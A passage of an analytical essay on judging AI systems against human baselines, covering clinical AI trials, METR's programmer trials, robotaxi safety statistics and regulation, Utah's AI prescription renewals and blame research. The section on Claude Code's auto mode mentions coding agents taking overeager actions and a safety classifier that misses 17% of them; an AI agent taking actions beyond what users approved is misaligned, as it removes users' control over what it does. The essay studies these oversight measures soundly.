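| Ordering tests | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

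The study's figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 50%. Patients reported little difference in how they felt. When called eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients didn't answer the call.

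The error rates may partly reflect how much the clinicians wrote down. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, and a rater who sees no record of a question may conclude that the clinician never asked it. The raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees were among the researchers.

Like MASAI, the study compares more than software. In the first month, when clinicians had the tool but little encouragement to use it, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be due to chance. Penda then coached the clinicians, appointed enthusiasts at each clinic and told individuals how often they had ignored red alerts. By the end, 20% of visits in the AI group still had an unresolved red alert, compared with 40% in the control group, where clinicians couldn't see the alerts. Clinicians without the tool got no comparable coaching,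 so the 13% reduction is the combined effect of the tool and the campaign to get clinicians to use it. Visits also took longer with the tool, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), reports a later trial designed to measure the effect on patients. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinical officers had the tool and 2.0% of those whose officers did not.

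After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, though the data are compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reverses the direction of the raw difference because the trial randomised officers rather than patients. One clinic contributed 90 patients with the tool and 585 without it, while another contributed 1,088 and 401. If some clinics see sicker patients than others, the raw percentages come from groups that were not equally sick, even though the trial was randomised.

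Reviewers again found better records with the tool, including more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. Patients did not clearly benefit, and the simplest explanation is that about 98% of them did well in either group, so even a large reduction in mistakes could prevent few failures. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in rarer events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, could take more than 100,000 patients. Clinicians in the same clinic may also have shared what they learned from the tool, which would make the groups more alike. These studies would support a company's claim that its tool reduces errors, but not a claim that it makes patients healthier.

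### Why nobody has randomised the streets

A city could in theory assign streets at random to robotaxis or human drivers, but most trips would cross both kinds of street, and a car can't switch between human and automated driving at each corner. Closing streets to human drivers would also send them elsewhere and change the traffic there too. Pedestrians would have to take part whether they wanted to or not, as they already do with today's robotaxi services.

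Comparing cities where robotaxis arrived at different times doesn't solve the problem either, because the fleets are too small to visibly change a city's crash total. In the IIHS study, Waymo's driverless cars drove about 0.02% as many miles as people did.

The closest existing substitutes for a real control group are comparisons of insurance claims and the crash rates that Chen and colleagues weighted by location. Both use real human drivers on similar roads, but the human drivers and the automated cars may not have made the same trips.

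A ride-hailing company that offers both kinds of car could come much closer to a real control group by randomly assigning each ride request to a human driver or a robotaxi. If it included only passengers who agreed to take either, both groups of trips would have the same mix of streets, hours and weather. The control group would be professional drivers, whom robotaxis often replace. At the crash rates in the IIHS study, 5 million miles in each group, or about a million five-mile trips, would lead to about 20 crashes with human drivers and 6 with robotaxis, which would probably be enough to show a difference. The company would have to include the miles both kinds of car drive without passengers and count crashes by the same rule for both groups. The trial would still be far too small to compare deaths.

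### METR's trials of programmers

In programming, researchers can randomise individual tasks. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI for each one. Because the developers had defined the tasks beforehand, they couldn't make AI look productive by splitting the work into smaller pieces.

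The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. The result is now dated, since they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The study also compares people with and without AI, as MASAI does, and measures time rather than mistakes. But it is good evidence that people can be badly wrong about how they would have done without AI, even on work they have just finished.

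METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that tasks took the original developers 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (15% less to 9% more). It warned that these figures were unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

Some developers refused to join for that reason. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks assigned by coin flip to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made these problems worse.

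An invented example shows the effect of holding tasks back. A developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI saves 1 hour on each of seven tasks and 8 hours on each of the other three, saving 31 of the 100 hours in total. If the developer submits only the seven, the trial will measure a saving of 10%. The coin flip is still fair, but it covers only the tasks where AI saves the least time. METR therefore thinks its estimates are likely a lower bound on the real benefit.

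A trial that counted bugs would have the same weakness. AI would look safer than it is if developers held back the tasks on which it makes the most mistakes, and more dangerous if they held back the tasks on which people make the most.

METR has considered several other designs, each with a drawback. Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole trial would stop them from choosing tasks strategically, but even more of the enthusiasts might refuse to take part. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would also prevent strategic choice, but developers would no longer be doing their own work. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules.

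### When few people still work without AI

The control group in METR's second trial was weakened because developers had got used to AI, and the same is likely to happen in other jobs. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI in breast screening. As more regions do so, it will become harder to find radiologists who still read every mammogram without AI, and to justify withholding it from women for a trial.

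Those who still work unaided may also get worse at it. Sánchez describes a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found adenomas (growths that can become cancer) in 28.4% of patients before their clinics adopted it, but only 22.4% afterwards. This was a single before-and-after study, so something other than AI may explain the drop. If AI did cause it, the drop would distort later comparisons. Suppose doctors with AI find adenomas in 30% of patients. That is 1.6 percentage points more than unaided doctors found before, but 7.6 points more than they find now. An evaluator who used only the later group would credit the AI with making up for a loss of skill that it had caused.

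Without a control group, researchers tend to go back to relying on a hypothetical one. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked, among other things, how long they would have needed to produce equally valuable work without AI. The median answers to the survey's three questions about value implied that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. METR adds that randomised trials may become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI increases.

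Epoch AI had language models estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, to make the changes that 41 main contributors made to OpenAI's Codex software. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the contributors' working days produced changes that the models estimated would have taken over 24 hours without AI. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

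Where nobody works without AI any more, a randomised trial can still inform many decisions. A hospital that already uses one AI system and is considering another should compare the new system with its current practice, including the old AI, and a trial can do that. But it can't measure the total effect of AI compared with people working without it, including any new kinds of failure that have become normal since AI was introduced.

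Researchers have to collect evidence of how people perform without AI before its use becomes widespread. A hospital about to adopt AI could first record how often its doctors miss a disease without it, and keep the cases so that later systems can be tested on them. It could also introduce the AI in randomly chosen departments first, while the others are still willing to wait.

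## Using the comparison to decide on deployment

Whether to deploy an AI system depends on both how it compares with people and how good it has to be. Regulators, companies and their critics use four main rules to set that standard.

| Rule | What the system has to show | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the average human (positive risk balance) | It causes less harm in total than the people who do the work now. | The remaining harm may fall on different people. |
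| At least as good as a careful and competent human | It matches a skilled, attentive and law-abiding person, in results or in behaviour. | Nobody has measured how often that person fails. |
| No unreasonable risk | It has no known fault that its maker ought to have fixed. | It may still be worse than people for no identifiable reason. |
| Better than the best available alternative | It causes less harm than any other realistic option, including people with assistance. | The best option may be one that nobody will pay for. |

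### Three cars and four rules

Suppose average drivers seriously injure 100 people per 100 million miles, careful and competent drivers injure 60, and average drivers whose cars brake automatically and can't exceed the speed limit injure 45. A regulator is considering three automated cars (all the numbers are invented).

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injuries per 100 million miles | 80 | 50 | 30 |
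| Known fault | None | None | Drives past stopped school buses |
| Better than the average driver (100)? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| As good as a careful and competent driver (60)? | No | Yes | Yes |
| No unreasonable risk? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Better than the best alternative (45)? | No | No | Yes |

A different set of cars passes each rule, and no car passes all four. Car C's result under the second rule also depends on what the regulator compares. Car C injures half as many people as careful drivers do, but a regulator who examined behaviour instead of counting injuries would reject it because a careful driver stops for a school bus.

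The third rule includes no comparison with a human. A car that injured 150 people could pass if nobody found a specific fault to repair. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines a city where every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old. There might be no defect to justify a recall, but the roads could become much more dangerous, because most of today's drivers are older and safer.

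Koopman would treat the rules as separate minimum requirements, so a good result on one can't make up for failing another. They include causing no more harm overall than comparable human drivers, avoiding crashes as well as a competent commercial driver, and not shifting risk onto any identifiable group. A car must also have no unresolved defects and must obey the rules of the road unless it has a good reason not to.

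In the example, these requirements would probably allow Car B and reject Car C, although Car C injures 20 fewer people. Rejecting Car C would be hard to defend if nobody could do anything about its fault. But its maker could fix the fault, or keep the car away from school buses until it does, and Car C would then be the best choice under every rule.

How useful the fourth rule is depends on who is choosing. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* objects that human drivers are a poor standard, and cites an estimate that drivers die at ten times the rate of public transport passengers. If so, a robotaxi that cut its passengers' risk by 80% would still be twice as dangerous for them as the bus. A city deciding how to spend its transport budget should make that comparison. But The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*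 answers a similar objection by arguing that Waymo costs taxpayers nothing, and that better crossings and cycle lanes are no reason to ban it. The rule is therefore less useful for deciding whether to permit robotaxis, unless they take many of their passengers from buses.

### What British law requires

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* combines the first two rules. It requires the government to set safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles' safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers", and making British roads safer than they "would otherwise be". Meeting the first aim doesn't guarantee the second, because cars as safe as careful drivers could still make the roads less safe if they mainly replaced careful drivers and led people to travel more.

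The transport secretary may authorise a car if, in the minister's opinion, it can drive itself safely and legally in the places and circumstances its maker intends. "Legally" means with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction", so the Act doesn't demand a perfect record. Every authorised car must have a company with general responsibility for making sure it continues to meet the test.

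The Department for Transport published ten draft principles in June 2026 and proposed holding automated cars to the standard of careful and competent drivers, not a higher one. It argued that nobody had defined a higher standard in a measurable way, and that demanding more than the UN regulation would delay the cars and their benefits. In an earlier consultation, some critics wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that automated cars could meet this one.

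The department also decided against a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to show whether a car meets such a target, and collision figures become available only after the minister has had to decide. The draft instead describes behaviour that examiners can test, such as anticipating hazards and responding to the emergency services. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for motorway systems. It defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to begin training as a driving examiner.

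Two of the draft principles address problems that an average can hide. One is that automated cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The other is that human data used for comparison should come from similar places, and from British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. The department cites Waymo's American results, which compare its cars with average drivers, as evidence that automated cars can improve safety. Those results wouldn't meet the department's own standard for a comparison, though it acknowledges that they may not apply to other companies or to Britain.

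The Act gives little support to the excuse that a human would have failed too. The minister can suspend an authorisation on suspicion that a car has committed a traffic infraction, whether or not a human would have done the same. Suspension is optional, though, so the minister may still consider what a human would have done.

In June 2026, this part of the Act was not yet in force. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The minister can't authorise any car under the Act until both Houses of Parliament have approved the principles.

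### What the UN regulation requires

The UN forum approved two versions of its rules in June 2026 because countries belong to two agreements. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that UN Regulation 185 will bind countries that require government approval before a car goes on sale, such as EU members. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template for countries including the United States, China and Canada, which decide for themselves whether to adopt it.

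Regulation 185 requires an automated car's safety to be "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". The regulation states this standard "as a general concept", so it doesn't set a crash rate. Because the manufacturer must also demonstrate that the system poses no unreasonable risk, the regulation combines the second and third rules.

| | Britain's Act | UN Regulation 185 | Global Technical Regulation 26 |
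|---|---|---|---|
| Who must show that the car is safe enough | The company, under a procedure still to be settled | The manufacturer | The manufacturer |
| Who judges | The transport secretary | A government approval authority | Depends on the country |
| Position in late 2026 | Principles in draft | Open to objections until late January 2027 | Approved, but not binding |

The manufacturer makes its argument in a safety case, a document that gives the reasoning and evidence for each claim about the system's safety. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that regulators will also audit the manufacturer's choice of test scenarios to check that it covers conditions the car could reasonably be expected to meet. In countries where manufacturers certify their own cars, such as Canada, no official has to approve the car before it goes on sale.

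Manufacturers will have considerable freedom to choose which human driver their cars are compared with. The older Regulation 157 supplies models of a careful driver, but under the guidance proposed for the new rules, each manufacturer is asked to explain how it defines and applies the concept. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposal includes no presumption that one approach is better than another. This allows for very different systems, but an authority could end up comparing one car with a simulated driver and another with an examiner's checklist. Countries bound by Regulation 185 will also recognise one another's approvals, so a car approved in one of them on a weak comparison could be allowed on roads in many others.

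According to the United Nations notice, the regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object. GlobalAutoRegs lists a guidance document dated 13 November 2026, prepared for that month's forum meeting. The United States will follow its own process. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says that a country unable to adopt the template must notify the forum and explain why.

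### Whether early release would save lives

The best-known argument for the first rule comes from Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes their model. The model compares American road deaths if automated cars go on sale once they are slightly safer than the average driver with deaths if regulators wait until the cars are nearly perfect. The table shows two of the model's scenarios.

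| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point, compared with average drivers | 10% better | Nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | About 90% better by 2035 | – |
| Time until automated cars drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In all 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves ran, early release saved more lives in the long term, and in most it also saved more in the near term.

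The early cars save about 22,000 lives a year on average over 50 years, and the late ones about 19,000 a year over 30 years. Most of the difference in total lives saved comes from the extra 20 years on the road. But the early cars are about 90% safer by 2035, five years before the late cars go on sale. The comparison assumes that cars improve more slowly if nobody can buy them, because developers learn from the miles customers drive. If developers could reach the same standard by 2035 with test fleets and simulation, waiting for it would delay sales by 15 years instead of 20.

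RAND's model calculates deaths from users' assumptions about how fast cars will improve and how quickly people will adopt them. RAND stresses that the model doesn't predict either one. Agreement across 500 scenarios is reassuring only if they include the futures in which early release would go badly.

It is hard to know whether a car really is 10% safer. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that developers might need to drive hundreds of millions or hundreds of billions of miles to demonstrate their cars' reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. At the IIHS study's human rate of 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 27 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing a 10% reduction in fatal crashes. That is about 100 times the distance Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026.

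Injury crashes are much more common, so about 160 million miles might be enough for them. But that calculation treats the human rate as known exactly. In San Francisco, the choice of boundary alone more than doubled the estimated human rate, an uncertainty far larger than 10%. A regulator who adopted RAND's threshold could easily approve a car that was worse than average.

The result also depends on which drivers the cars replace. In the earlier example, the average driver had 4 crashes per million miles and careful drivers had 2. A car 10% better than average has 3.6, so it prevents crashes only if dangerous drivers account for more than 8% of the miles it takes over. They drive 10% of all miles, so a car that appeals mainly to careful people could easily fall short of that share. If cheap rides also led people to travel over 11% further, a 10% reduction in deaths per mile would no longer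 reduce total deaths.

Kalra's own conclusion was more cautious than the numbers. A backlash after a crash could stop the whole industry, she said, so the right threshold is probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband had co-founded a company developing automated vehicles, and said that this had no influence on the research.)

The model is a good argument against demanding perfection. It is a much weaker argument for releasing cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers, because nobody can verify so small an advantage before release. If a car appears 50% or 80% safer, the estimate can be off by far more and the car will still be safer than a human driver.

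### Whether the statistics settle the matter for Waymo

David Zipper argued in a Bloomberg article that nobody yet knows whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers. The Argument replied that cities are deciding whether to allow Waymo, which has far more data than its competitors, and don't have to decide about robotaxis in general. It compared treating all robotaxis alike to judging commercial airlines by the crashes of small private planes.

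Zipper wrote that robotaxis make mistakes people wouldn't, such as driving into floodwater. The Argument compares how often this happens with how often people do dangerous things that robotaxis don't. It concludes that Waymo's cars put people in danger roughly 80% to 90% less often than human drivers do, judging by injuries, serious injuries and airbag deployments.

The Argument considers the data on deaths too limited to show that Waymo's cars have an advantage over human drivers, but thinks the large reduction in injuries is a good enough reason to expect fewer deaths. Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles and been involved in two fatal crashes, neither clearly caused by the robotaxi. Koopman favours a method that assigns each vehicle in a crash an equal share of the deaths, which gives Waymo 0.47 of a death. At the human average of one death per 80 million miles, one would expect about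 1.6 deaths over the same distance.

Koopman draws almost the opposite conclusion about which evidence to use: "The comparison to humans is valid, but the net statistical approach is not." Koopman accepts comparing robotaxis with people one incident at a time, but considers Waymo's statistical claims overstated. Even if they were true, Koopman adds, they wouldn't apply to other companies.

Koopman's longer essay gives better reasons for caution. A new software release or a new city can make an old crash record a poor guide to future crashes, as the school bus fault showed. The distribution of harm matters too. Koopman imagines that automated cars reduce American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that all 10,000 are children on school crossings, hit by speeding cars that ran red lights. Most people would find this unacceptable despite the 30,000 lives saved.

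The thought experiment shows that total deaths aren't all that matters, but it doesn't show that banning the cars would be right, since 30,000 more people would die each year under a ban. The obvious response would be to make the cars slow down near schools or avoid them. British law allows for this, because the minister authorises a car for particular locations and circumstances.

The Argument has the stronger case on whether Waymo's cars have injured fewer people than average drivers would have. It conceded that independent researchers ought to check Waymo's analysis, and its case has become stronger since because the IIHS study has done much of that checking, though with Waymo's own mileage and crash reports. Koopman's rejection of net statistics goes too far, and even the longer essay makes an overall advantage one of the minimum requirements.

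But the statistics don't show whether Waymo is safe enough under the other rules. An 82% reduction in injury crashes compared with average drivers doesn't excuse a fault that Waymo could fix, or show how a careful driver would have approached the school in Santa Monica. Koopman suggests asking whether the car could reasonably have avoided a crash, whoever was to blame. Engineers can then learn from an incident even if most humans would have crashed too.

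### Cruise's claim and its suspension

In late September 2023, Cruise published a comparison of its driverless cars with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, prepared with university researchers. Ride-hail drivers were a sensible benchmark for a robotaxi company. Cruise reported that over its cars' first million driverless miles, they had 65% fewer collisions than the human drivers, and 74% fewer collisions with a meaningful risk of injury.

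Days later, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another driver had hit. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits. The department said that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

The crash barely affects the comparison. Cruise's figures imply about 23 collisions in the million miles, compared with about 65 for human drivers. One more collision would have reduced Cruise's advantage from 65% to 63%. A million miles also provides very little evidence about serious harm. At the human rate in Waymo's latest figures, average drivers would have had only about 0.2 serious-injury crashes over that distance.

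The comparison was therefore informative about minor collisions but apparently made no difference to the suspension. The department applied something closer to the third rule, and it no longer trusted what the company told it. That distrust would be a good reason to act even if the 65% figure was accurate, because regulators depend on companies to report the crashes behind such figures. As The Argument notes, the incident effectively ended Cruise's self-driving programme.

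### AI prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah announced a programme that lets an AI system from Doctronic renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Doctronic had reported that its system's treatment plans agreed with clinicians' plans in all but four of 500 urgent care consultations, or 99.2% of the time. The system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases, so the 99.2% figure partly reflects how often different diagnoses lead to compatible treatment.

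Urgent care is also a different task from renewing prescriptions. Somebody with a sore throat needs a diagnosis and a plan, while a patient renewing a blood pressure drug usually needs the same drug again. The hard part of renewal is noticing the exceptions, such as a patient whose kidneys have got worse or who has started a new drug that interacts with the old one.

Agreement is a poor measure of that ability. Suppose 1,000 patients ask for a renewal and clinicians would refuse eight of them. A program that approved every request would agree with the clinicians 99.2% of the time and miss all eight patients who needed protection. Shared mistakes also count as successes, because the clinician's decision serves as the right answer.

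Utah's safeguards are more relevant than the 99.2% figure. The programme excludes some riskier drugs, and doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medication before the system acts alone. But if eight in 1,000 requests should be refused, 250 requests will contain only two of them on average, with a 13% chance of containing none. The state could learn more by adding test requests that a careful doctor would refuse and reporting how many the system catches.

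The comparison could easily mislead anyone who reads 99.2% as the programme's success rate. The programme may still be a good idea, because some patients run out of medication when they can't get an appointment. A fair evaluation would count the resulting harm as well as the harm from wrong renewals.

### Letting a coding agent work without approval

Companies that build coding agents make similar decisions about how much an agent may do alone. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced an "auto mode" for its coding agent Claude Code, which normally needs the user's permission for many of its actions. In auto mode, a separate AI classifier reviews these actions and blocks any it flags as dangerous, so the user has to approve far fewer.

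Anthropic cited a human baseline in which users already approved 93% of permission requests, and took this as a sign that people had stopped paying close attention. That is plausible, but the approval rate alone doesn't show how many dangerous actions people let through.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. Users who approve 93% at random would let through about nine of the ten. Users who read carefully might also approve 93%, but refuse all ten dangerous requests and 60 harmless ones they didn't want. Anthropic reported that its classifier missed 17% of a small set of real overeager actions by agents. At that rate, it would miss about two of the ten dangerous requests, making it much safer than the first group and less safe than the second.

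Anthropic could measure the difference by slipping harmless imitations of dangerous requests into ordinary work and counting how many users approve them, much as Evans and colleagues slipped mammograms into a clinic's regular work. The right comparison also varies by user. For those who had already switched off permission requests, even an imperfect classifier is an improvement.

The baseline informed this decision because it revealed a real weakness in human review, but it can't show that auto mode is as safe as an attentive programmer. After its outage, Amazon instead required a second person's approval, which helps only if that person reads the change.

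### How people blame machines and humans

Public reactions also affect deployment, and experiments suggest that people judge machines and humans by somewhat different standards. In *Public perception and autonomous vehicle liability* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues gave about 5,000 participants descriptions of crashes in which another vehicle was at fault. Participants held the maker of a blameless automated car more liable than a blameless human driver. They also paid more attention to the automated car and were more likely to imagine how it might have avoided the crash or reduced the damage.

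Many people judge a crash by imagining a different response from the car. This is also a counterfactual comparison, but with a better machine instead of a hypothetical human. A company that says a human would have crashed may therefore be right and still fail to persuade them. Their comparison can be reasonable, since Koopman recommends much the same test for engineers.

People don't always blame the machine more. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked participants about fatal crashes in cars that a human and a machine controlled together. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have.

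The researchers warned that the public might therefore underreact to faults in partly automated cars. A human error can draw attention away from a machine's error even when both contributed. In the Austin school bus case that involved a human assistant, investigators had reason to examine both the assistant's wrong answer and the car's reliance on it.
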